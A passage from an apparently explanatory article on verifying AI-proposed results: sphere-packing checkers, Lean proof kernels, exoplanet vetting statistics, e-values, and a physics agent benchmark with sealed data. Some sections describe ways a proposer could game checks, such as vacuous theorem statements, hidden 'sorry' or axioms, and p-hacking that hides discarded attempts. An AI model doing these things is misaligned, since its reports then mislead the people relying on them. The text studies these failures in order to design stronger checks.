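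Takhanov and colleagues also tried to fit more spheres. Their best attempt at 842 has a largest inner product of 0.500901018602, and an attempt at 844 has 0.5044042665. Neither is a kissing arrangement, and they don't claim otherwise. But a checker that allowed a tolerance of 0.001 for rounding would accept anything up to 0.501, so it would wrongly accept the 842-sphere attempt as a record. A tolerance of 0.005 would also admit the 844-sphere attempt. If the spheres in the 842-sphere attempt were 10 cm across, the worst overlap would be about 0.09 mm, too small to notice in a picture or a physical model.

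A checker that allows for rounding error should tighten the limit rather than loosen it. If rounding could have changed an inner product by at most 10<sup>−12</sup>, the checker should accept only values up to 0.5 − 10<sup>−12</sup>. Interval arithmetic does this automatically. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound that enclose it, rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and accepts a pair only if the upper bound on its inner product is at most 0.5. Takhanov and Yun (2026) certified their numerical arrangements this way in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*. Intervals can't confirm a touching pair, whose inner product is exactly 0.5, because the upper bound will usually be slightly above 0.5. Takhanov and Yun checked those pairs by exact calculation and used intervals for pairs with inner products clearly below 0.5.

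The 841-sphere arrangement has a margin of about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, so a simpler check can multiply every coordinate by 10<sup>10</sup>, round to the nearest whole number, and apply the whole-number test. Rounding changes each cosine by less than a billionth, well within the margin, so the rounded vectors should pass. Their lengths are no longer exactly equal, but the test allows for that by multiplying the two squared lengths on its right side.

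Takhanov and colleagues published a Gram matrix, which is a table of the inner products of all pairs of vectors. The checker has to recover twelve coordinates for each vector and test those. If it checked only that no entry off the diagonal exceeds 0.5, it would accept a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, which describes 841 mutually perpendicular directions and so requires at least 841 dimensions. The checker also has to take its limit from the definition of the problem, because the paper's introduction misprints the bound as 1/3, and a checker using that value would reject a valid arrangement.

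### When the checker only samples

Some properties of a mathematical object involve infinitely many cases, and a checker may test only some of them. One EinsteinArena problem asks for a polynomial of degree 69, with every coefficient 1 or −1, whose largest absolute value on the unit circle is as small as possible. The checker evaluates the polynomial at a million points on the circle. The true maximum may lie between two of these points, so the computed score can be lower than the true one. Bernstein's inequality limits how fast a polynomial can change along the circle, which implies that the true score is at most about 0.02% above the computed one. The agents' best score of 1.28093 is more than 4% below the earlier 1.34093, so this error is too small to account for the improvement.

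Another problem on the site, related to the distribution of prime numbers, requires a function to stay at or below 1 for every x from 1 upwards. The checker tests ten million random values of x from a limited range. This sampling can miss a violation inside the range, and unless the checker uses the same draws each time, the same submission could pass once and fail the next time. The function changes only at whole numbers, so the checker could test every whole number in the range instead. Values beyond the range would still need a proof.

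### What a valid arrangement proves

If the checker is sound, an arrangement of 604 spheres that passes proves that the kissing number in dimension 11 is at least 604. It doesn't rule out 605, because that requires a proof covering every possible arrangement. A failed search for a larger arrangement is weak evidence that none exists. Takhanov and Yun looked for room to add a sphere in dimensions 25, 30 and 31, found none, and warned that this didn't show that no room existed. They then added spheres in all three dimensions by a different method.

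Passing the check doesn't establish a record either, because a record is a claim about what other people have published. In September 2026 Takhanov and Yun reported 197,058 spheres in dimension 25 as a new lower bound. But a catalogue that Yang and colleagues compiled between 24 and 27 September already had a public value of 197,579, which they raised to 197,580. Takhanov and Yun's arrangement is still valid. Yang and colleagues state in their theorem that each arrangement exists and keep the dated comparisons in a separate catalogue, which is a sensible model for reporting such results.

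Kissing number records now change so often that any quoted value needs a date. Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024) lists the best known bounds for dimensions 1 to 48, but the January 2024 version predates all the AI results. In September 2026, both Yang and colleagues and Takhanov and Yun gave 604 as the latest value for dimension 11. On 3 November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) reported improvements in all thirteen dimensions. Yang and colleagues had also improved the bounds in seven of these less than six weeks earlier. The November paper's bounds passed a check in exact integer arithmetic, and its certificates and code are public.

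Checking that an arrangement is valid also doesn't explain its structure. *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12* (2026) set out to explain the dimension-12 result and found that 816 of the 841 points stay close to a simpler 840-point arrangement, while the other 25 are exceptions. The simpler arrangement has a compact description using quaternions (a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers). This description may help in looking for larger arrangements.

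### From examples to a theorem

An AI system sometimes proposes a pattern that should work for every size of a problem. Running a checker on many sizes can refute the pattern but can't prove it, so it needs a proof. In their work with AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues took one such pattern from a search to a formal proof.

The problem is to find finite-field Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. The points come from a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and the coordinates wrap round at the edges. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. For p = 5, the grid has 125 points and 31 directions, with 25 parallel lines in each direction. A checker can go through all 775 lines and confirm that a proposed set contains at least one in every direction. Each larger prime needs a new check, so checking cases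 one by one can't cover all of the infinitely many primes.

AlphaEvolve found a general construction written as a program. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which derived a proof that the construction works and an exact formula for its size. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean. The Lean proof covers the three-dimensional case, and people checked the arguments for four and five dimensions by hand. A mathematician reading a long proof can skip over a gap that looks routine, whereas Lean won't accept the proof until someone fills the gap.

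### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is an expression that has that type. Programmers know types as labels such as "whole number" or "text", which stop a program from dividing a word by three, for example. Lean's types are much richer and can express statements such as "there are infinitely many primes". Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type that represents the statement being proved.

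Suppose h is a proof of "if P, then Q" and p is a proof of P. Lean treats h as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying h to p gives a proof of Q. Before accepting this step, Lean checks that the type of p, which is the statement p proves, matches the type h requires. If p proves only a slightly weaker statement, Lean rejects the step. A proof of "for every whole number n, S(n)" is also a function, and applying it to 5 gives a proof of S(5).

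A small program called the kernel carries out these comparisons by checking every step of the finished proof against a short list of rules. Bugs in the rest of the system, including the tools that search for proofs, cannot make a sound kernel accept a false proof, because the kernel also checks whatever those tools produce. It checks proofs that a language model writes in the same way.

An acceptance test for a Lean proof needs two further conditions. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, and add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether `sorry` was used. The test should compare this list with the few standard axioms that most of Lean's mathematics uses and reject the proof if it relies on anything else. It should also confirm that the proposer hasn't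 altered the theorem or the definitions it depends on.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It has no access to the question that a person had in mind, so somebody has to confirm that the two match. In Lean, the claim that at most 12 spheres can touch a central one in three dimensions could look like this:

```lean
theorem at_most_twelve
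    (S : Finset (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)))
    (unit : ∀ x ∈ S, ‖x‖ = 1)
    (apart : ∀ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, x ≠ y → inner ℝ x y ≤ 1/2) :
    S.card ≤ 12
```

In words, if S is a finite set of three-dimensional vectors of length 1, and any two different vectors in S have an inner product of at most ½, then S has at most 12 members. This theorem is hard to prove. The part `x ≠ y →` restricts the inner-product condition to different vectors. If it were deleted, the condition would also apply to each vector paired with itself, where the inner product is 1, so S would have to be empty. An empty set has at most 12 members, so a proposer could prove the altered theorem in a few lines. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, even though it would establish nothing about spheres.

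The error is easy to miss because the altered statement looks more demanding than the original. One way to catch it is to also require a proof that some known example satisfies the conditions. The 12 vectors from the start of this section, scaled to length 1, satisfy the original conditions but not the altered ones. Lean's conventions can cause similar errors. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and it defines division by zero to give 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different in Lean.

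Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the statement depends on definitions, which may depend on other definitions. If a proposer writes its own definition of "kissing arrangement", the reader has to check that too. Definitions from Lean's shared mathematical library are safer, because many people have used them in proofs that would have failed if the definitions were wrong.

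### OpenAI's mathematics releases

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many of them come with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

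*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* calls the release the largest demonstration so far that a machine can check claims that no human has checked by hand. That description is fair for the manuscripts with complete Lean proofs, provided that the formal statements match the results announced in the text. Specialists still have to check the other manuscripts entirely by reading them. If confirming a formal statement and its definitions took an hour on average, one mathematician would need about eighteen working weeks to confirm 722 of them, while refereeing that many papers in full would take years.

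The Navier–Stokes claim depends on its own proof, not on the number of manuscripts. The open problem is whether three-dimensional flows that start out smooth always stay smooth. Mathematicians settled the two-dimensional version decades ago. The wording of the formal statement is especially important here, because a theorem with the wrong dimension, or with an extra condition on the starting flow, could pass the kernel and still leave the problem open. Specialists therefore need to confirm both the proof and exactly what it proves.

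### Scientific arguments from accepted assumptions

The same paper, published in November 2026 by three chemists in Moscow, proposes to extend this approach to the other sciences. An AI agent translates a scientific question into a mathematical model, states its assumptions and proves an answer from them in Lean. A scientist then reads the Lean code for the assumptions and the conclusion, and accepts or rejects them. If the scientist rejects something, the agent revises the argument. The scientist doesn't have to read the steps in between, because the kernel has checked them.

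This was tried on four small tasks with two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol. Both agents produced an accepted proof for every task after one to six rounds of human review. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, of which the reviewer had to read 16 to 97.

| Task | Agent | Main assumptions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten balls from a box of 50 were all black; how likely is the next to be black? | both | a particular family of distributions for the number of black balls | 313/384, about 0.815 |
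| When should you add salt to heating water so that it boils soonest? | both | steady heater, simple heat loss | adding it at once is no slower |
| How many fish are in a (simulated) lake? | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | eight species; a central estimate of how easily surveys detect fish | mean of 5,870–5,880 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | eight species; a different detection model | mean of about 3,388, calculated outside Lean |
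| How long does coffee take to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C? | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | the mug stores no heat | about 22 minutes; proved range 18–35 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | the mug stores heat too | 30–32 minutes; 18–59 over the stated ranges |

In the coffee task, both agents assumed a room at 20 °C and a rate of cooling proportional to the temperature difference between the coffee and the room. That difference falls from 70 degrees to 40, so the cooling time is ln(70/40) divided by a cooling constant. Lean can check this derivation completely, but not whether the constant is right for a real cup. The constant depends on the size of the cup, how easily heat escapes from it and whether the mug absorbs any. One agent left out the heat stored in the mug and the other included it, which helps to explain why their answers differ by eight minutes or more. To find out which answer is closer, someone would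 have to measure how fast a real cup of coffee cools.

In the lake task, the two means differ by a factor of 1.7. Claude's agent also varied how easily surveys detected fish, above and below its central scenario, and the mean ranged from about 2,830 to 17,100. The proof is valid in each scenario. The paper counts both agents' answers as correct, but it specified the expected answer only as a set of probability distributions, so two quite different populations could both qualify. The reviewer also had to read a larger share of each agent's proof in this task than in any other, about a fifth, which is consistent with the idea that questions that depend more on observation leave more for a person to judge.

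Agreement between agents can't replace that judgement. The ball task gave the average share of black balls in such boxes (0.75) and its standard deviation (0.1), but not the shape of the distribution. Both agents chose the same shape, the beta-binomial, and so got the same answer. Suppose instead that nearly half the boxes hold 32 or 43 black balls and the rest hold 33 or 42, with each pair split equally. If the proportions are right, the average and standard deviation are exactly as stated, and the answer drops from 0.815 to about 0.80. The difference is small here, but neither proof could have revealed it.

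The assumptions might also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion. A reviewer who reads the assumptions one by one might find each reasonable. As with the sphere theorem, it helps to require an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

The main limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that Lean works by deduction, from assumptions to consequences, while scientists often reason from observations to a theory that would explain them. Data can't make such a theory a theorem unless the scientist also assumes something like a probability model. For gene G, Lean could prove that a median difference of at least 1 on the log2 scale means at least a doubling, but not that the sequencing machine measured expression accurately or that the patients were typical of people with the disease. The paper suggests building databases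 of expert-certified assumptions so that reviewers don't have to judge the same ones repeatedly. That would work well for the heat capacity of water, but much less well for how easily a survey detects fish in an unstudied lake.

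## Checking signals and patterns found in data

Code can settle whether 604 spheres overlap because their coordinates contain everything the claim depends on. A claim about a signal in measurements is harder to settle. If a telescope records a star dimming by 0.1% every four days, the cause could be a planet, a second star, the camera or chance. Code can calculate how often noise alone would give a pattern at least this strong (the p-value) and accept the candidate if noise would rarely do so. The check is still deterministic, but some of its results will be wrong, and whoever builds it has to measure how many.

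The calculation also depends on what counts as noise. In *Determining the impact of post-main sequence stellar evolution*, Bryant and Van Eylen (2025) looked for planets around 456,941 stars that have begun to age and swell. Their search scored each signal by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the depth of the dips in a star's brightness with the scatter in the data. To choose a threshold, they ran the same search on 1,103,700 artificial brightness records that contained only random noise. Since 99.99% of these records scored below 8.42, they set the threshold at 8.5. Fewer than one planet-free star in 10,000 should then pass, or at most about 46 in the whole survey.

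The search of the real data produced 17,096 detections, from which Bryant and Van Eylen ended up with 130 planets and candidates. The threshold limited false detections from the kind of noise it was designed for, but most of the other detections must have come from sources the artificial records left out, such as instrument faults, variable stars and pairs of stars that eclipse each other. Astronomers therefore put each detection through further tests, called vetting.

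### How LEO-Vetter tests a possible planet

A planet that passes between its star and the telescope blocks a little starlight. The dip in brightness, or transit, repeats once per orbit, and its depth is roughly the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. The Earth dims the Sun by only about 84 parts per million (Liu, 2026, *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence*).

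*LEO-Vetter* (Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues, 2025) describes a public program that vets signals from NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS). The program takes a star's brightness record, called a light curve, and the period, timing and duration of the proposed dips. It runs thirteen tests for noise and instrument faults, four for eclipsing stars, and one on the images. A signal must pass all of them to count as a planet candidate. The table gives the main tests with their default thresholds.

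| Test | What it is meant to catch | The signal fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | dips too weak to trust | the signal-to-noise ratio is below 6.2 |
| Transit shape | dips that a transit model fits little better than a straight line | the model's advantage on a standard fit score is below 60 (below 30 with more than ten dips) |
| Sine wave | pulsating or spotted stars | a sine wave fits with a significance above 15 and the period is under 10 days |
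| Single event | one deep glitch that supplies most of the signal | with ten dips or fewer, the strongest has over 88% of the total signal-to-noise ratio |
| Data gaps | stray light at the edges of the record | at least half the dips lie near a gap |
| Odd-even depth | two stars eclipsing each other | odd and even dips differ in depth by more than 3 standard errors |
| Secondary eclipse | a bright companion passing behind the star | there is a significant second dip that a planet couldn't explain |
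| V shape | two stars that only graze each other | the radius ratio plus the off-centre distance of the crossing, in star radii, reaches 1.5 |
| Radius | companions too large to be planets | the radius is over 22 times the Earth's |
| Off-target light | dips that come from a neighbouring star | the source is more than 15 arcseconds from the target |

The odd-even test catches searches that report half the true period of two stars orbiting each other. Each star eclipses the other once per orbit, and a search may take these two eclipses for the same event. Successive dips then come from different stars, so their depths usually alternate. Suppose the odd dips average 1.00% and the even ones 0.80%. If each average has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, the difference is 3.5 standard errors and the signal fails. If the standard error is 0.05, the difference is 2.8 and the signal passes.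 A pair of stars that fails the test in a quiet record could therefore pass it in a noisier one.

If the search does find the right period, the fainter star's eclipse shows up as a second dip between the main ones. Very hot giant planets can also cause a faint second dip, so LEO-Vetter makes an exception if the second dip is less than a tenth as deep as the main one and light from a planet could plausibly account for it.

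The radius limit is about twice the radius of Jupiter, or about 22 Earth radii. If the star is half as wide as the Sun, a 10% dip implies a companion of about 17 Earth radii, which passes, but if the star is as wide as the Sun, the same dip implies one of about 35 Earth radii, which fails. The result depends on a star catalogue as well as the light curve, so an error in the catalogue can change it.

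Each TESS pixel covers 21 arcseconds of sky (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so light from several stars often falls on the same pixel. To locate the source of a dip, LEO-Vetter subtracts the average image taken during the dips from the average image taken outside them. The difference should look like a single star at the source's position. For strong signals, this method can locate the source to within about a fifth of a pixel.

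### Measuring false rejects and false accepts

Kunimoto and colleagues used an injection test to measure how many planets LEO-Vetter wrongly rejects. They added the dips of one artificial planet to each of about 172,000 real light curves of small, cool stars and ran the search again. The search found 62,410 usable artificial signals. LEO-Vetter passed 91.00% of them, which is its completeness, and the other 9% are false rejects.

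The completeness figure leaves out artificial planets the search never found. When those are included, only about a third passed both stages, partly because many were too small to detect. Astronomers need the combined figure to estimate how common planets are.

To measure false accepts, a builder needs realistic data in which every signal is false. Kunimoto and colleagues made such data by scrambling observations from TESS, which usually watches a patch of sky for about 27 days, or two of its orbits around the Earth. They swapped the data from the two orbits within each of these periods and then shuffled the periods. This breaks up the regular dips of any real planet but leaves each stretch of noise as it was. The search found 15,655 usable signals in the scrambled data, and LEO-Vetter rejected all but 14 as false alarms.

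The team behind Kepler, an earlier NASA telescope, also searched light curves that it had turned upside down. This inversion turns a planet's dips into bumps, which the search ignores, so any dip it finds is false. Inversion works well only if the noise is about as likely to go up as down, and in TESS data, stray light from the Earth and Moon isn't symmetrical. Small, cool stars also often flare, and inversion would turn the flares into dips that the real data don't contain. For these reasons, Kunimoto and colleagues used only scrambling.

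Even a false-accept rate of 14 in 15,655, or about 0.09%, matters when the real data contain many false signals. LEO-Vetter rejected 17,895 signals in the real data as noise or instrument faults. At the measured rate, about 16 more should have passed. Since 529 signals passed the noise tests, about 3% of those are probably noise or instrument faults. Kunimoto and colleagues report this as a reliability of 96.97%.

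Kunimoto and colleagues used the same simulated signals to set many of LEO-Vetter's thresholds and to measure its performance, which tends to overstate that performance. Before the image test, LEO-Vetter passed 125 of 135 previously catalogued candidates that nobody had shown to be false. That rate, about 93%, agrees well with the measured completeness. But when the team applied the same thresholds to 300,000 larger, hotter stars, the false-accept rate rose from 0.09% to 1.12%, and reliability fell to 88.19%. Anyone who applies a checker to new data should therefore repeat both the scrambling test and the injection test.

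Three of the ten rejected candidates were confirmed planets. One of them, TOI-715.01, scored 5.6 on the test for consistently strong dips, below the required 7.8. All three passed when Kunimoto and colleagues used measurements taken every two minutes instead of less frequent ones. The planets had failed because of the data supplied to the checker, but the verdicts would not have shown this.

Scrambled data may also lack some kinds of false signal. Dallas, Mullally and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars as Ground Truth* that false alarms are harder to simulate than planets, because simulating them requires knowing how often each source of noise occurs. They instead searched 324,530 TESS light curves of stars that Kepler had already observed with much less noise, and used Kepler's catalogue to judge which signals were real. The catalogue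 is imperfect because it includes eclipsing stars, and it is most useful for fainter stars and short orbits.

### What one survey removed, and what another let through

*The occurrence rate of planets around subgiant stars* (Dutta and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports 42,031 signals from a search of 282,904 stars. LEO-Vetter removed 40,682 of them, leaving 1,349. Dutta and Chaturvedi checked these by eye and discarded another 430, which left 919 for detailed modelling. They had lowered the vetter's minimum signal-to-noise ratio from 6.2 to 5 and otherwise kept thresholds that Kunimoto and colleagues had tuned for much smaller stars, so the published 97% reliability doesn't apply to their list.

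Astronomers disagree about inspecting candidates by eye. Some of the 430 rejected signals had periods that were multiples of the true one, and others came from poor-quality light curves, so the inspection clearly removed errors. Bashi, Kunimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exoplanets in ancient stellar populations* that any manual step introduces biases that nobody can measure. The survey of subgiants measured its sensitivity with 565,808 artificial planets, too many to inspect by eye. A final check by a person does little harm when the goal is a list of promising targets. But estimating how common planets are requires a measured error rate for every step that can discard a planet, so a fully automatic pipeline is safer for that purpose.

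Bashi and colleagues used LEO-Vetter on 2,025 signals from old stars in the outer part of our galaxy, and five passed. For one of these, TOI-5962.01, follow-up observations with ground-based telescopes showed that the dips came from a fainter companion star 1.7 arcseconds from the target, so the claim that a planet orbits the target star was false. LEO-Vetter allows an offset of up to 15 arcseconds, and its image test could not have separated two stars that close anyway. The object causing the dips may still be a planet, but it could also be a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) or a third star.

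Two of the other four also failed when Bashi and colleagues fitted a more detailed model. LEO-Vetter's quick fit tends to underestimate the size of objects that only graze the edge of the star. The more detailed model gave radii of about 24 and 27 times Earth's, above the limit of 22. That left two of the five accepted signals as planet candidates. This result is consistent with the reliability of 97%, because that figure covers noise and instrument faults, and none of the three rejected signals was noise.

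Reanalyzing the TESS images could not have shown with confidence which star TOI-5962.01 belongs to, so the check needed new observations. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues more generally that verifying claims in much of empirical science takes experiments, controls and independent replications, not just analysis.

### Which of these searches use AI

None of the surveys above used AI to propose signals. Bryant and Van Eylen, Kunimoto and colleagues, Dallas and colleagues, and Bashi and colleagues used box least squares, a conventional method that tries many periods and durations and picks the box-shaped dip that fits best. Dutta and Chaturvedi used a program called nuance, which fits the dips and a statistical model of the star's variability together. LEO-Vetter consists of formulas and thresholds, though a conventional optimiser chose many of the thresholds.

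Liu's review includes a 2025 AI search by Salinas and colleagues, in which a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) searched TESS light curves and proposed 214 new candidate systems. TransitNet and DELOS are neural-network searches of Kepler data, and PANOPTICON has so far worked only on simulated data for a future telescope. Other systems, such as ExoMiner, use AI to classify signals that another method has already found. Liu stresses that all these searches produce signals that need further scrutiny.

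Using LEO-Vetter to check signals proposed by an AI would take some work. The network found only a single dip in 88 of the 214 systems, and LEO-Vetter would reject all 88 because it requires at least three dips. LEO-Vetter's reliability was also measured on the false signals that box least squares tends to find. A neural network may produce different false signals, possibly ones that look more like planets because it was trained on examples of planets. The builder would therefore have to run the new proposer on scrambled data and measure the false-accept rate again.

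### Correcting for many attempts

Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are real. The checker accepts any candidate with a p-value below 0.01, and the test has 80% power, so it accepts 80% of real effects. On average, it will accept 16 of the 20 real candidates and 1% of the 980 false ones, or about 10. About 38% of the accepted results are therefore false, even though each false candidate had only a 1% chance of passing.

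A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accept below 5%, the checker requires a p-value below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The expected number of false accepts falls from about 10 to 0.05, but the stricter threshold also misses more real effects. With a normally distributed test statistic, power drops from 80% to about 23%, so the checker finds only about five of the 20 real effects. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5%, as in the test for gene G, is a compromise. In this example, it would find about nine real effects and, on average, 0.5 false ones.

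Both corrections need an accurate count of the attempts. Suppose instead that the proposer tried 100,000 patterns and submitted the 1,000 with the lowest p-values, without reporting the rest. If none of the patterns is real, about 1,000 of them will have p-values below 0.01 by chance, so nearly every submission passes the uncorrected test. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 lets through about five, a hundred times as many as the checker's owner expects. The right threshold is 0.05/100,000, or 0.0000005, but the checker can't calculate this from the submissions.

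*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls this p-hacking, whether or not the agent represents it that way. It adds that typical pipelines don't record the comparisons that an agent discards. Logging every attempt would help, but even a complete log may not give a usable count of comparisons. If an agent plots the data, notices a bump and tests only that bump, the log will contain one test, even though the agent would have tested a different bump if the noise had been different.

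### Why held-out data repair the count

Held-out data solve this problem because the proposer has never seen them. Suppose the checker tests the 1,000 submissions on held-out data, again with a threshold of 0.00005. If all of them are noise, the expected number of false accepts is 0.05. This holds whether the proposer tried 1,000 patterns or 100,000 to find them, because luck in the old data doesn't carry over to the new data. Only the candidates tested on the held-out data count as attempts.

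This also rewards the proposer for being selective. If it submits only its 20 best candidates, the threshold can be 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Power then rises from 23% to about 64% for an effect of the strength assumed above, if the held-out dataset is as large as the first. But the proposer can't use the held-out data in its search, so it may miss weaker effects altogether.

Astronomers can often get held-out data by waiting. If a proposed planet has a period of four days, its star should dim six or seven times in the next 27 days of observation, at times that can be calculated beforehand. If the proposer has fixed the period, timing and depth of the dips in advance, the new light curve tests them directly. A match rules out a chance pattern in the old noise, but not a pair of eclipsing stars, which would also cause regular dips.

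*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated what happens when a proposer uses the final test data to make its choice. A system compared new models with its current one, and none of the new models was a real improvement by the test's standard. When the system chose the new model before seeing the test data, it wrongly accepted 0.052% of them. When it used the test data to pick the best of 64 variants and judged the winner on the same data, the rate rose to 3.802%, about 73 times as high. When it picked a variant the same way but judged it on fresh data, the rate was 0.063%. Even the highest rate was within the test's nominal limit of 5%, but only because this test is very cautious.

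Held-out data become less reliable as a test with repeated use. If the proposer revises its candidates in response to the checker's verdicts, the next round no longer tests them on unseen data. The held-out data must also be independent of the search data. For example, splitting a medical dataset at random by scan can put one scan of a patient in the search data and another in the held-out data, and a pattern specific to that patient will then pass the check.

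### E-values and POPPER

A conventional test fixes the amount of data in advance, but AI agents often run one test, look at the result, and then decide whether to run another. Multiplying the p-values from these tests does not give a valid combined p-value. For example, three tests that each have a p-value of 0.3 are weak evidence, but the product is 0.027, which looks significant. When there is no real effect, three independent tests give a product that small about 30% of the time.

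E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a £1 bet against chance, from which a gambler can't expect to profit if there is no real effect. If three tests give e-values of 3, 4 and 2, a gambler who starts with £1 and reinvests everything has £3, then £12, then £24. Without a real effect, the probability that the total ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, so a total of £24 is enough to accept the effect at a 5% error rate. An e-value below 1 counts against the effect and reduces the total.

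*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses this method. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute hypotheses. One language-model agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another writes and runs the code, which returns a p-value. A fixed formula then turns the p-value into an e-value. In the published example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The formula in that example amounts to 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

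| Round | What POPPER tested | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whether ZAP70's protein physically binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | whether ZAP70's expression rises and falls with that of genes in the pathway across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | whether variants that change ZAP70's expression also change the pathway's activity | no result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
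| 4 | whether rare variants in ZAP70 go with relevant immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

The total passes 20, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues don't list an e-value for the third round, but their final total implies that it counted as 0.5, the same as a completely negative result. A single test would need a p-value below about 0.0006 to reach 20 on its own, compared with 0.05 in a conventional test. This stricter requirement makes it possible to stop or continue after every round.

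Multiplying the e-values is valid only under these conditions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the individual tests.
- The agent must choose each test and dataset without having seen the data it will use, and the p-value must be valid given everything seen before.
- The decision to stop may depend only on the evidence collected so far.

Round 2 probably breaks the condition about individual tests. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in immune cells, so their expression could rise together in tissues that contain more of those cells, even if neither affects the other. A tiny p-value would then be correct but would not be evidence of regulation. The test for gene G had the same confounder. POPPER uses a language model to judge whether each test is relevant, and Huang and colleagues say that this satisfies the condition only approximately. Although POPPER's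 arithmetic is deterministic, its 5% guarantee therefore depends on the language model's non-deterministic judgement.

It is also hard to guarantee that the agent hasn't seen the data. POPPER's biological tests use public databases, and a language model may have read papers that report what those databases contain. Overlapping data can also produce false positives. When Guo simulated closely correlated measurements and counted each as new evidence, a worthless candidate passed 73% of the time. Combining each correlated group into a single measurement reduced this to 1.3%.

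Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled its error rate across six fields. In a study with nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, it matched their performance in about a tenth of the time. These results concern one hypothesis at a time, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) likewise describes POPPER as a way to test a single hypothesis through several sub-hypotheses. If POPPER checked the 1,000 candidates from the earlier example at a 5% error rate each, it could accept up to 49 of the 980 false ones. Guo ran a simulation in which no candidate was a real improvement and found that, without a correction across candidates, repeated e-value tests had falsely accepted at least one by the 500th candidate in 99.9% of runs. With e-values, the checker does not have to decide in advance how many times to test one hypothesis, but it still has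 to correct for the number of hypotheses.

### Blind analysis and sealed data in particle physics

Suppose physicists remeasure a particle's mass and get a value that disagrees with the accepted one. They look for mistakes, find one, correct it, and stop looking once the result agrees. Every correction may be justified, yet the accepted value has influenced when they stopped. Blind analysis prevents this. Physicists develop the method on simulated data with added signals of known size, while the part of the real data that could contain the signal stays hidden. The method is ready when it recovers the added signals to within its own stated uncertainty. They look at the hidden data only after the method is final.

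*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) used the same idea to test AI agents. Agents can already reproduce published physics measurements, but an agent that reports the accepted mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, may have remembered it. The benchmark changes the mass from one dataset to the next, so the remembered value is wrong in a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV.

Each agent gets up to 7.5 hours, access to the web, a standard simulation and one public practice dataset. It submits an analysis program, which the organisers freeze and run offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets, depending on the task. The organisers built these datasets from simulations of the CMS detector at CERN, varying the true values and the detector's behaviour. Some datasets may contain no signal, which penalises a program that always finds one. Two of the four tasks measure properties of the Higgs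 boson, and the other two calibrate the detector.

The scoring rule rewards precision and honest uncertainties together. For each dataset, the penalty relative to an expert's analysis is

ln(σ/σ<sub>ref</sub>) + ½(z² − 1)

where σ is the agent's stated uncertainty, σ<sub>ref</sub> is the expert's, and z is the agent's error divided by σ. An agent that matches the expert's accuracy and reports the right uncertainty has a z² of 1 on average, so its penalty is zero. If it claims half that uncertainty, the first term improves by 0.69, but z² rises to 4 and adds 1.5. The net penalty of 0.81 brings the score down to about 20% of the expert's, before the benchmark's other terms. Claiming double the right uncertainty costs less and leaves a score of about 53%. The other terms check the method, e.g. whether the fitted model describes the data.

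Novák and colleagues tested eleven models in 99 sessions per task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert score (with an uncertainty of 8 points), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No model with openly available weights exceeded 10%. No session matched the expert on three of the tasks. On the fourth, calibrating the energy of jets (sprays of particles), six sessions of Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert with corrections that were about as accurate but had about half the stated uncertainty. The expert had allowed for flaws in the simulation, which the sealed datasets don't vary, so the benchmark penalised a precaution that would make sense with real data.

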